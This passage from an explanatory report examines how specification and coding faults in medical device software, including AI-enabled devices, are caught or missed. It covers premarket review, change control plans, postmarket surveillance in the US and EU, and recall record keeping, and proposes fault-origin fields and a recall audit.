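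However, this describes only the failures that remained after the system had worked on the requirements. When the researchers removed that stage, failures rose from 31 to 125. Unclear or incomplete requirements therefore seem to have been the larger obstacle at first. The remaining failures may have been mostly coding faults because the system had resolved many of the problems with the requirements before it wrote any code.

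The study was also unlikely to detect some specification faults. The researchers wrote two to four yes-or-no criteria for each request and counted an attempt as successful if it met them all. No users judged whether the new function was what they needed. The system did better on requests with deliberate defects, such as a missing purpose, than on well-formed ones (93% against 88%). Fahim and Ferrari suggest that vague requests allow a wider range of acceptable solutions. For a medical device this would be concerning, because software can satisfy a vague requirement in dangerous ways.

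AI could also introduce specification faults. ReqEvolve fills in missing details with the most plausible answer instead of asking the user, then derives both the tests and the code from that answer. If the answer is wrong, the code can still pass every test. For example, an infusion pump's developers might never notice that the AI had chosen a maximum dose suitable only for adults.

Integration faults are hard to classify too. Fahim and Ferrari suggest making integration and completeness explicit requirements, so the missing instruction would count as part of the problem. An AI system that writes one component without knowing another's limits could repeat the communication failures that Lutz found between spacecraft teams.

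None of this gives a reliable forecast for medical devices. Fahim and Ferrari exclude safety-critical software from their system's scope, and GPT-4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, which may integrate code much better. The other recent evidence is indirect. Coding errors still dominated Garousi's sample of business software defects from 2024 to 2026, when AI coding tools were already common. Device makers could produce better evidence by recording whether the requirement or the code was wrong for each fault they fix, and whether a person or an AI system wrote each of them.

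## What regulators review before a device is sold

Before a device goes on sale, an FDA reviewer can read the requirements, hazard analysis, test results and other documents that recall researchers almost never see. The reviewer may therefore find a specification fault before it hurts anyone. But the manufacturer writes these documents, and the usual form of review compares the device with an older one, which is a weak check on requirements that both devices share.

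### The documents in a submission

Devices that need review reach the American market by three main routes. The riskiest need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Most others go through 510(k) clearance.

Regulators do not review some software before it is sold. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes an exception for certain programs that advise health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. Developers can find it hard to tell whether their software counts as a device.

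FDA guidance from 2023 sets out which software documents manufacturers should submit. They provide a fuller set if a software flaw could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, assessed without counting any protective measures.

| Document | Who submits it | What a reviewer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management file | Everyone | A hazard with no safeguard |
| Software requirements | Everyone | Requirements that conflict or are too vague to test |
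| Architecture diagram | Everyone | A safeguard that depends on the part it should protect against |
| Detailed software design | Higher-risk devices | A design that cannot meet a requirement |
| Tests of the whole system | Everyone | A requirement that nobody tested |
| Tests of individual units and their integration | Higher-risk devices (others summarize) | Weak testing of a critical function |
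| Known faults left in the product | Everyone | A fault that is more dangerous than the manufacturer thinks |

In the first hypothetical history of the silent patient monitor, the submission would include both conflicting alarm requirements, so a careful reviewer could spot the conflict. The test report would not help, because it would list the silence as a pass.

The list doesn't include source code, so the reviewer relies on the manufacturer's tests to reveal programming errors. The FDA also doesn't normally inspect the manufacturer before granting 510(k) clearance. By law it can't withhold clearance because a factory breaks the quality system rules, unless the violation is likely to create a serious risk to health. Most 510(k) submissions contain no clinical study. Fu argued in 2011 that software needs review by independent experts, and cited a complaint from an infusion pump workshop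 that the 510(k) process was mostly a checklist, which gives less assurance as devices become more complex.

A submission also usually covers one manufacturer's product. Fu cites an FDA official's account of a case in which one company's software randomly displayed another company's CT images as mirror images. The fault was somewhere in the interface between the two products, so a reviewer who examined either product alone might have found nothing wrong.

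### How an old fault carries over

To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, an older device that is legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

Comparing a new device with an older one is better at revealing new faults than faults the two share. Suppose an old infusion pump displays 0.9 as ".9", and a new pump has the same display requirements. The two displays match, so the comparison gives the reviewer no reason to question the missing zero. If a programmer introduces an error that makes the new pump deliver 10% too much, a test against the old pump should reveal it.

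Fu asks when a software flaw in a recalled predicate implies the same flaw in the new device. A coding error carries over only if the manufacturer reuses the code or repeats the mistake. But a specification fault can carry over even if a different company writes the software from scratch, because that company may copy the old device's functions, limits and warnings to make the comparison easier. In 2023, the FDA proposed in draft guidance that manufacturers avoid predicates with design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems. This can help manufacturers avoid copying known faults, but many specification faults never lead to a recall.

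Small losses can also accumulate. If a detection program's sensitivity is allowed to be up to two percentage points lower than its predicate's, and each new product uses the previous one as its predicate, sensitivity could fall from 92% to 82% in five steps. Comparing every product with the original would prevent this.

The predicate may not contain software. Fu doubts that a function in hardware is a suitable comparison for the same function in software, because the two fail in different ways. David Feigel, a former head of the FDA's device center, wondered where radiation equipment software got its first predicate.

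### Which safeguards catch which faults

Manufacturers have methods that target specification faults more directly than a comparison does. The table gives judgments of what each method can catch when people use it well.

| Safeguard | Specification faults | Design and implementation faults |
|---|---|---|
| Code testing | Few, since the expected results come from the specification | Many, under the conditions tested |
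| Static analysis | Almost none | Common coding errors, such as overflows |
| Requirements review | Conflicts, vague wording and listed hazards with no requirement | Few |
| ISO 14971 risk management | Missing protection against hazards the team identifies | Can limit the harm from faults nobody has found |
| STPA | Unsafe interactions between parts that each work as specified | Some design faults |
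| Usability testing | Confusing or missing interface requirements | Interface errors that users run into |
| Clinical studies | Wrong assumptions about patients or use | Faults that occur often enough |
| Assurance cases | Safety claims with no evidence behind them | Gaps in testing |

Testing is less conclusive for software than for most hardware because software can behave very differently for nearly identical inputs. Fu gives the example of a radiation system that delivers doses of 20 and 40 centigrays correctly but may still deliver 32 incorrectly. Programming languages with strict checks can reduce coding errors. Fu also recommends formal specifications, written in mathematical language so that software can check the code against them. This removes ambiguity and can expose contradictions, but the specification may still omit a requirement that nobody thought of.

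Under ISO 14971, the international standard for device risk management, the manufacturer lists the ways a device could cause harm in its intended use and in foreseeable misuse, estimates the risk of each, adds protection and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard ranks a safer design above a protective measure such as an alarm, and a protective measure above a warning in the manual. For software, manufacturers commonly assume that a failure will happen, because they have no sound way to calculate its probability. Under that assumption, the Therac-25 analysis would not have relied on its estimate of a one in 100 billion chance that the computer would select the wrong energy. The method still protects only against hazards the manufacturer has listed.

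Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) helps analysts build that list more systematically. They first define the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it were missing, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or if it lasted too long or ended too soon. They then look for possible causes. Because these causes need not include a broken part, analysts can use STPA to find dangerous situations in which every component meets its specification.

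There is encouraging but limited evidence that STPA, a hazard analysis method, can find design problems early. In *Extending STPA to Improve the Analysis of User Interface Software*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues added questions based on usability principles, such as whether a device gives the same feedback in similar situations. They applied the extended method to the preliminary design documents of Gantry-2, an experimental radiation therapy system that another team had already analyzed with standard STPA. They found all the design issues that team had found, plus some new ones. One new issue was that the main console showed a "patient not ready" alert but the remote console did not, so an operator could start treatment too early. This seems to be a missing requirement, and they found it without needing to test the finished system.

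However, the developers evaluated their own extension, on one system, and could consult the earlier results. Finding every known issue is therefore less impressive than it would be for a team that had not seen those results. A fairer test would give the same documents to several independent teams, half using each method, and count the real hazards and false alarms each team reported.

Usability tests and clinical studies can reveal requirements that no document mentions, but they may miss rare problems. FDA guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If 5% of nurses make a mistake, a test with 15 nurses has a 54% chance of revealing it. If 1% make it, the chance is 14%. The choice of participants matters too. Fu reports a belief that some manufacturers base the requirements for infusion pumps mostly on conversations with physicians, although nurses are the main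 users. Even if none of the 300 patients in a clinical study is injured, the true injury rate could be as high as about 1%.

### Assurance cases and machine learning

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a device is safe. For an infusion pump, the main claim might be that the pump will not give a dangerous overdose in hospital use. The manufacturer divides this into smaller claims, for example that the pump rejects excessive doses and that nurses notice its warnings. It then links each claim to test results or other evidence. The FDA has recommended assurance cases for infusion pumps since 2014.

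The format makes gaps easier to see. A reviewer can ask why the manufacturer used a test with engineers to support a claim about nurses, or why no claim covers a power failure. Fu describes a similar approach from a National Academies report on dependable software, in which designers choose the claims and supply direct evidence for them. Fu warns that the results are only as meaningful as the claims. If the manufacturer never considers children, a convincing case for adult patients can hide the danger to children.

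Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, applies this idea to machine learning. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the model's safety requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and an argument for why that evidence is good enough.

AMLAS can turn choices about data into written requirements. Developers of an eye-disease detector might state that the training data must include every camera that clinics use, then show how many photographs came from each. A reviewer can check that statement but couldn't see an undocumented assumption about cameras. But AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system, so a mistake in those requirements can carry through. Researchers have published worked examples, but no comparison appears to show that products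 developed with AMLAS have fewer faults or cause less harm.

### American rules in December 2026

The FDA's most detailed advice on AI-enabled devices is still a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, from January 2025. It recommends that submissions include details of the training and test data, the model's performance in different groups of patients, and plans for monitoring. Appendices cover usability evaluation and provide an example of a model card, a short public summary of a model and its limits. The recommendations are nonbinding, and manufacturers can use another approach if it complies with the law.

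The FDA put the final version on its second-tier list of guidance priorities for fiscal 2026 but did not publish it that year. The agency then moved the document to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). It does not appear to have published the final version by early December.

The draft addresses some of the specification faults found only in trained models. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device center, said developers should validate algorithms in the population that will use them. Such validation could expose a poor choice of training population, but not necessarily a wrong label, because a test in the right population can still compare the model's output with the wrong answer.

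For generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, the rules are at an earlier stage. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on assessing risk, reviewing products before sale and monitoring them afterward. The paper's framework covers how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Draft guidance is another priority for fiscal 2027.

The quality system rule in force since February 2026 is binding, unlike the guidance documents. It incorporates ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to plan and review their design work, verify and validate the result, and control later changes. Inspectors can now read internal audits and management reviews, which the old rule generally kept from them. These records might show that a company knew its requirements were incomplete, but inspectors usually see them only after a 510(k) device is on sale.

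### A plan for retraining an image classifier

A manufacturer that retrains a model may need a new submission for each significant change, unless the FDA has approved that change in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that all three routes to market can include such plans, and that some changes will still need a new submission. By law, only the version that the FDA originally authorized can be a predicate for later devices, so updates under a plan cannot gradually lower the standard for comparison.

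Suppose a company sells a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its plan allows retraining on new photographs but no change to the intended use. The company tests each new version on photographs from 2,000 patients, 400 of whom have the disease according to specialists who graded the photographs. A version is acceptable if it meets three criteria:

1. It finds at least 90% of the 400 cases.
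2. It correctly clears at least 88% of the other 1,600 patients.
3. On a clinic computer, it gives the same answers for 100 sample photographs as it gave in the laboratory.

| Problem with the new version | Result | Released? |
|---|---|---|
| A programming error attached labels to the wrong patients during training | It finds 71% of cases | No |
| The clinic software swaps two color channels | Its answers for the sample photographs differ | No |
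| It works poorly with one type of camera | It finds 92% of cases overall | Yes |
| It misses disease that the specialists also missed | Its score is unaffected | Yes |
| It gives confident answers for blurred photographs | The test includes no blurred photographs | Yes |

The criteria catch the two coding errors but not the other three problems, because in those cases the criteria themselves are wrong or incomplete. In the camera problem, for example, 360 of the 400 test cases come from an older camera and 40 from a newer one. The new version finds 342 of the 360 (95%) but only 26 of the 40 (65%), for a total of 368 of 400 (92%). In a clinic that takes half its photographs with each camera, the program would find only 80% of cases.

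The company could require at least 85% for each camera, or 34 of the 40 cases from the newer one. This would reject the faulty version, but 40 cases are too few for a reliable test. A version that truly finds 90% of cases with that camera would fail about 10% of the time, and one that truly finds 75% would pass about 10% of the time. If the company tested five retrained versions that each truly find 75%, and the results were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. A plan should set a minimum number of cases for each important group and limit how often the company can retest on the same cases.

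The specialists' mistakes can also make the criteria reject a better model. Suppose that 60 of the 1,600 supposedly healthy patients have early disease that the specialists missed. The current version raises 160 false alarms, none of them among these 60 patients, so it clears 90% of the 1,600. A new version that detects all 60 and gives the same answers for everyone else would seem to raise 220 false alarms, so it would clear only 86% and fail the second criterion. To solve this problem, the company would need a better way to establish who has the disease, not more accurate programming.

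The FDA can question the criteria when it reviews the plan. After that, a reviewer doesn't have to approve each update, so an error in the criteria can affect every later version. But the company writes the criteria in the plan before it knows the results, and a reviewer can ask where the photographs came from and how specialists graded them.

### European rules in December 2026

In the European Union, private organizations called notified bodies assess most medical software before sale. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and suitable data for training and testing. These directly address some specification faults of trained models. The Act also lets providers specify some later changes in advance, much like an American change control plan.

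The high-risk requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to take effect for most AI-enabled devices on August 2, 2027 (DLA Piper), but an amendment postponed this to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU's main safety laws (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The European Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and it is now in force (CADE, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*).

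The European Commission wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, but lawmakers rejected this in the May 2026 agreement on the amendment, as Gleiss Lutz notes. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, objected that companies would face parallel obligations under two laws. It wanted AI requirements to apply only through the device rules.

The exemption could return through a separate reform of the device rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the AI Act's list of the product laws it covers. Germany's association of testing companies warned in September that this could still remove devices from the act's scope (TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)). Both its members, who sell testing, and manufacturers, who would face fewer requirements,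 have an interest in the outcome. Parliament's health committee has since adopted a position that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the reform is not yet law.

The reform would also move some software into lower risk classes that don't require a notified body (Baker McKenzie, 2025). A device counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs an outside assessment, so software moved to the lowest class would probably be exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements too.

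### The dispute over clinical studies

Lee and colleagues found more recalls among AI-enabled devices with no reported clinical validation, but the difference was much smaller and uncertain in Ren and colleagues' adjusted analysis. In response, regulators could require a prospective study before clearance, or grant clearance for a limited time and renew it only if the manufacturer provides evidence from actual use.

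Opponents of stricter rules emphasize cost and delay. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment and help foreign competitors. The letter is about generative AI in general, not a specific proposal for clinical trials, and its opening argument does not estimate the delay. The Chamber also accepts that rules can be poorly calibrated "in either direction".

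Prospective studies can take a long time because few of the patients they enroll may have the disease. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, researchers need about 139 patients with the disease. They may find 139 old scans of such patients in an archive fairly quickly. But if 1% of new patients have the disease, a prospective study must enroll about 13,900, which takes more than a year at 50 per working day.

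Supporters of prospective studies can reply that archived scans may leave out the blurred images, unfamiliar cameras and misunderstandings that cause trouble in practice. The market may also give manufacturers too little incentive to look for these problems. Fu cites a study of device recalls which found that poor quality does not generally bring severe financial penalties. But a prospective study can also mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of medical need would have passed a prospective study that measured patients' costs.

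Whether requiring a study before sale would prevent more harm than it causes depends on how common and how dangerous faulty devices are. Suppose each sound device prevents 20 serious injuries a year, while each faulty one causes 50 a year for the two years before anyone notices. A study that delays every device by a year and stops all the faulty ones reduces total injuries only if more than one device in six is faulty. If the study stops only half of the faulty devices, the threshold rises to two in seven. But if each faulty device causes 500 injuries a year and the study stops them all, it reduces total injuries even when only 2% of devices are faulty. This is a reason to require prospective studies for the most dangerous uses but not for every device.

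Time-limited clearance avoids the initial delay. In the first version of the example, if renewal after one year removed every faulty device, it would halve the injuries those devices cause without holding back any sound ones. But patients use unproven devices in the meantime, hospitals may hesitate to buy products that could lose their clearance, and a small company may withdraw a sound device because it can't afford the study.

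The EU already limits certificates from notified bodies to at most five years. According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposed reform would end these fixed cycles. Supporters of time-limited clearance could argue that the cycles are too long to be a good test of the idea. In the example, users would have noticed the fault three years before a five-year certificate expired.

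## Monitoring devices after sale

Selling a device before the evidence is complete is safe only if somebody notices its faults in use. Even a thorough premarket review misses some faults. Over a third of the high-risk therapeutic devices approved in the past decade had serious recalls, and no consistent characteristics set the recalled ones apart, according to RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. Specification faults are hard to notice in use because the device does what its developers intended. When somebody finds one, the public record rarely shows that it began in the specification.

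### From complaint to recall

Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug. If the nurse suspects the pump, the hospital complains to the manufacturer, which decides whether it must report the event. American rules generally allow 30 days to do so. The manufacturer's engineers investigate, perhaps by reading the pump's log, reproducing the overdose and comparing the code with the requirements. If the company corrects its pumps to reduce a risk to health, it must notify the FDA within ten working days. If there is no such risk, it only has to keep its own record of the correction.

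The engineers can often tell whether the requirement or the code was wrong, but little of what they learn reaches the public.

| Stage | What somebody knows | What usually goes no further |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The nurse sees what the pump did | Events that looked normal |
| Complaint | The manufacturer has the hospital's account and perhaps the log | Details that nobody thought relevant |
| Investigation | Engineers have the requirements, design, code and test records | Nearly all of these documents |
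| Adverse event report | The FDA has codes and a narrative | The stage of development that went wrong |
| Recall | The public has a short reason and one cause code | Most of the reasoning behind them |

Some reports lack even a narrative. In *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023) collected about 515,000 MAUDE reports from January 2008 to June 2010 and had to discard more than 4% for this reason. Manufacturers can also send the FDA grouped summaries of certain malfunctions instead of individual reports. A summary can show that a malfunction is common, but it omits the circumstances of each case. Manufacturers had this option for 552 of the 903 AI-enabled devices (61%) that Ren and colleagues studied.

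*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found the FDA had accepted "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information from some companies. The researchers estimated that this led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events.

Software can help people find the reports worth reading, though probably less reliably than in tests. Luschi and colleagues trained a language model to recognize reports about health information technology. On 741 test reports, it made four errors, all false alarms, which amounted to about 1% of the irrelevant reports. But about half of the test reports were relevant, compared with 0.4% of the full collection of 515,000. At the same false alarm rate, the model would wrongly flag over 5,000 reports in the full collection and find about 1,850 relevant ones, so only about a quarter of the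 flagged reports would be relevant. People would still have only about 7,000 reports to read instead of 515,000.

### Why users may not report a specification fault

A frozen screen looks like a malfunction, but a pump that accepts a tenfold overdose without a warning seems to be working, and people may blame the nurse who entered the dose. A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort the record.

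Suppose coding faults and specification faults each injure 100 patients. Staff suspect the device in 60 of the injuries from coding faults but only 10 of those from specification faults, and they complain about half of the injuries they suspect. The manufacturer reports 80% of the complaints about coding faults but only 40% of those about specification faults, because in those cases it can more easily argue that the device worked as designed. The FDA then receives 24 reports about coding faults and two about specification faults, so specification faults seem to cause 8% of the injuries when they cause half.

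Testing before sale has the opposite effect, since it tends to leave a larger proportion of specification faults in released devices. Nobody seems to have measured either effect in medical devices.

Data from Ren and colleagues hint that reports without an obvious malfunction deserve attention. The team combined MAUDE reports with field safety notices from the regulators of 18 European countries. Manufacturers use these notices to tell customers about corrective action. The team then recorded which kinds of problem had come up for each device.

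| Problem reported for the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 38 | 11 (29%) |
| Output | 26 | 10 (38%) |
| Usage | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| No device or problem identified | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Insufficient information | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| All devices in the study | 903 | 43 (5%) |

Devices with reports in which nobody identified a problem were recalled about as often as devices with reported software problems. The numbers are small, and one device can appear in several rows. Widely used devices may also have more reports and recalls regardless of the kind of problem. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that deviations in use triggered recalls most often is too strong. The difference between 12, 11 and 10 recalled devices is negligible, and the study linked recalls to earlier or later reports about the same device, not to the reason for the recall.

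Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report or notice in either source. In some of these cases, the manufacturer may have found the fault before any user did. In others, users may not have noticed the fault, or the researchers' search by product name may have missed reports that users did file.

### Missed diagnoses, drift and quiet updates

Errors by a learned component can be even harder to notice. Radiologists miss some tumors even when they work without software, so a tumor that both the program and the radiologist missed looks like an ordinary clinical error. The FDA made a similar point in April 2026 when it rejected a petition from the Australian company Harrison.ai. The company had asked the agency to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review if manufacturers had a previous clearance and monitored their products after sale, arguing that radiologists readily notice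 changes in performance. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the FDA's reply that the patient's true condition may not be known until a wrong output has already led to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

A model can also get worse while its code stays the same. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patients, clinical practice, data inputs and hospital infrastructure as possible causes. The FDA uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing, but researchers often distinguish two kinds of change. If *x* is the input and *y* the patient's condition, data drift is a change in P(*x*), the mix of inputs, which can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner. Concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the chance of a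 condition given the same input. For example, a new treatment may mean that patients with certain test results no longer tend to deteriorate.

Drift can occur even if the original specification was right for the patients and equipment of the time. But hospitals replace scanners regularly, and a manufacturer that could have foreseen this should have required the device to detect or tolerate the change. By that standard, many harmful cases of drift are specification faults.

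A software repair may leave no recall record. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their count of recalls excludes software updates not labeled as recalls. Suppose a program's sensitivity falls from 92% to 85% and the manufacturer retrains it. If the specification required at least 90%, the device no longer met it, and the update looks like a correction. If the specification set no minimum, the manufacturer can more easily call the update an enhancement, and the fault may never enter the recall database.

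### Monitoring outcomes, inputs and subgroups

Manufacturers and hospitals can look for these problems without waiting for complaints.

| Method | What it compares | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | The device's answers with later diagnoses or events | Any fault that makes answers worse, including concept drift | Missed cases that nobody follows up |
| Inputs | Current images or test results with the training data | New equipment, different patients, corrupted data | Concept drift and wrong labels |
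| Subgroups | Results for different hospitals, cameras or kinds of patient | Failures that an average hides | Small groups and groups nobody thought to check |

Monitoring outcomes is the most direct method but needs many confirmed cases. Suppose a program should find 90% of cases of an eye disease, and the manufacturer investigates whenever it finds 84 or fewer out of 100. If the program still works properly, there is a 4% chance of a false alarm. If its sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the check has an 87% chance of detecting the drop. But if 5% of patients have the disease, a clinic must examine about 2,000 patients to find 100 cases.

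Clinics usually save work by examining only the patients the program flags, so they don't find the cases it misses. If 500 of 10,000 patients have the disease and the program wrongly flags 10% of the others, it raises 950 false alarms. At 90% sensitivity it also flags 450 real cases, so 32% of its alarms are correct. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the program misses 100 cases instead of 50, but 30% of its alarms are still correct, so the clinic sees almost no change. Examining a random sample of unflagged patients as well would give a better estimate of how many cases the program misses.

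Monitoring also has to measure the right outcome. Comparing the care management algorithm's predictions with patients' later costs would have shown little wrong, even if the comparison were made separately for each race. Only a comparison with patients' health revealed the fault.

Monitoring inputs is much faster because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. A program can detect on the first day that images from a new scanner are brighter than the training images. But this doesn't show whether the difference affects accuracy, so some alarms will be for harmless differences.

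Monitoring subgroups can also produce false alarms. If a manufacturer checks 20 independent groups each month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it can expect at least one false alarm in 64% of months. Requiring stronger evidence before an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of real failures. The manufacturer can reduce this problem by choosing the groups in advance and combining several months of data for the smaller ones.

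### Surveillance rules in December 2026

In a 2025 request for comment, the FDA asked how hospitals and companies measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. The agency noted that developers test many devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in a clinic change. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The request was for discussion only, and no guidance devoted to this kind of monitoring appears to have followed.

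The FDA returned to the subject in August 2026 with *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that also created no new duties. One idea in it is to accept more uncertainty about benefits and risks before sale in return for more monitoring afterward, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Comments closed on October 19.

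An exchange in which the FDA reviews the monitoring plan first would be easier to defend than the one Harrison.ai petitioned for in radiology software. That petition would have let manufacturers judge for themselves whether their monitoring was adequate, with no way for the FDA to evaluate each plan. In September, a final order confirmed that the four types of software in the petition still need 510(k) review (康 (2026), in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*). Even with FDA review of the plan, the exchange would still depend on the plan measuring the right outcome.

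In March 2026, FDA also launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database for publishing reports about all the products it regulates. It planned to replace MAUDE with AEMS in May, but The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in July, so the change may have taken longer. In *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects AEMS to offer device reports going back to 1986, faster updates and tools for comparing products. Reporting duties stay the same, so AEMS will make the reports easier to search but won't add information about where faults originate.

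Since September 29, 2025, the FDA has issued Early Alerts about potentially high-risk corrections and removals for all types of device. FDA Law Blog's *How Early is Too Early?* (2025) suggests that the agency relies on companies to volunteer information before they file a formal report. Early notice can benefit patients, but the cause of the problem may still be unknown. The FDA's update log, *CDRH New*, lists an August 21, 2026 alert about GE HealthCare's Portrait Mobile monitoring software. By September 3, the log also listed a correction in which the company "updates use instructions". Neither heading shows whether a requirement or the code was at fault.

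European rules require more of manufacturers. They must collect and analyze data throughout a device's life and, for all but the lowest-risk devices, write regular safety reports. They normally have at most 15 days to report a serious incident. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. Great Britain introduced similar duties on June 16, 2025.

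This trend reporting comes closer than the other duties to monitoring outcomes across a group of patients, and it could reveal a problem that no single case shows. But it depends on counting incidents, so somebody must first recognize each incident. If a program's missed diagnoses all look like ordinary clinical errors, the count may not rise.

### Codes for the origin of a fault

Two existing classifications could record more about causes. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, maintains codes for adverse event reports. FDA's *MDR Adverse Event Codes* describes seven sets of codes, three of which cover what the manufacturer investigated, what it found and what it concluded about the root cause. Manufacturers should choose the most specific code and may choose several.

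The codes for findings appear to have separate terms for errors in software requirements and errors in software design, so they could distinguish some specification faults from others. The codes for conclusions are broader and would put both under the device's design. The manufacturer chooses the codes, and a vague one such as "software problem" loses the distinction.

Regulators in the EU, Britain, Australia and the United States use the codes, according to Casus Consulting (2026), and serious incident reports in Europe must include a code for the device problem. That code describes the malfunction but not what caused it. Ren and colleagues' two coders agreed well when they assigned problem codes to 179 safety notices (kappa 0.80). There is no comparable figure for the codes that describe causes, which require more judgment.

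The other classification, AAMI SW91, is more suitable. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, an American standards body, published it in 2018 to classify defects in health software. It groups defects by the stage of development in which they arise, with separate categories for requirements, design and implementation. A manufacturer could use it for faults found both before and after sale, which would help to estimate how well testing catches each kind. There seem to be no public figures on how many manufacturers use it, and the FDA's recall database has no field for it.

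Neither scheme was designed mainly for trained models. A wrong label in the training data could count as a requirements error, but a shortcut that a model learned from correctly labeled data fits no obvious category. The FDA no longer adds event codes at manufacturers' request, so a new code would have to go through IMDRF, which usually revises its terms at least once a year.

### What a recall record should contain

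A few extra fields would answer most of the questions that the current records leave open.

| Field | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Earliest stage that went wrong | Requirement, design, code, training data or label, learned rule, configuration, unknown |
| Requirement involved | Sound, wrong, missing, ambiguous, conflicting |
| Evidence | Documents compared, failure reproduced, inferred from symptoms |
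| Part that failed | Learned component, other software, hardware, connection |
| First affected version | Original release or a named update |
| Missing safeguard | None, foreseeable before the event, recognized only afterward |
| How the company found the fault | Complaint, internal test, performance monitoring, regulator |
| Linked harm | Numbers of the related adverse event reports |

If the manufacturer is uncertain about the earliest stage, the record should allow several entries for it. Separate fields for the original fault and a missing safeguard would suit cases like the Therac-25, which involved both. The manufacturer should be able to revise the entries until the recall closes.

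This would add little work for companies that already investigate properly, because their engineers should know most of the answers. The FDA must periodically renew its permission to collect such information, and its log lists an August 28, 2026 notice about reports of corrections and removals. A renewal is a natural time to propose new fields.

### Auditing a random sample of recalls

New fields would only help with future recalls. To learn about past ones, researchers could choose software recalls at random and examine the manufacturers' requirements, design documents, code and test records. The number of files they need for a 95% confidence interval is approximately

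*n* = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*<sup>2</sup>,

where *p* is the true share of specification faults and *E* is the acceptable error. The number is largest when *p* is one half. About 96 files would then give the share to within 10 percentage points, and about 385 would give it to within 5. Either result would be far more precise than the range of 4% to 77% from Wallace and Kuhn's recalls.

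A statement about a single period would require fewer files. GAO counted 3,934 recall events in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. If software caused 15% of them, there were about 590 software recalls. A sample of 83 would be enough to estimate the share due to specification faults to within 10 percentage points, and a sample of 233 would narrow that to within 5.

The sample should consist of recall events, not database records. Capsul News' *Milestone Monday* (2026) found that a 28% rise in records was a 2.5% rise in events. Much of the difference came from two companies, Medline and Olympus, and from the way companies file recalls of kits. A random sample of records would include too many of these recalls. Researchers should also look beyond the FDA's software cause codes, which miss many software faults, and include recalls that are still open. Of the 182 recalls in Lee and colleagues' study,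 108 were unresolved when the study ended, and 20 of those had been unresolved for more than three years. Leaving out open recalls could exclude the faults that are hardest to explain.

Two coders should classify each file independently, using written rules for doubtful cases. A larger sample can't make up for mistakes in classification. Suppose the coders recognize 80% of specification faults but also mislabel 10% of other faults as specification faults. If specification faults make up 10% of the files, the coders will report about 17%. With 385 files, the confidence interval would run from about 13% to 21% and exclude the true share. Engineers who know the correct classification of some cases could check how often the coders are wrong.

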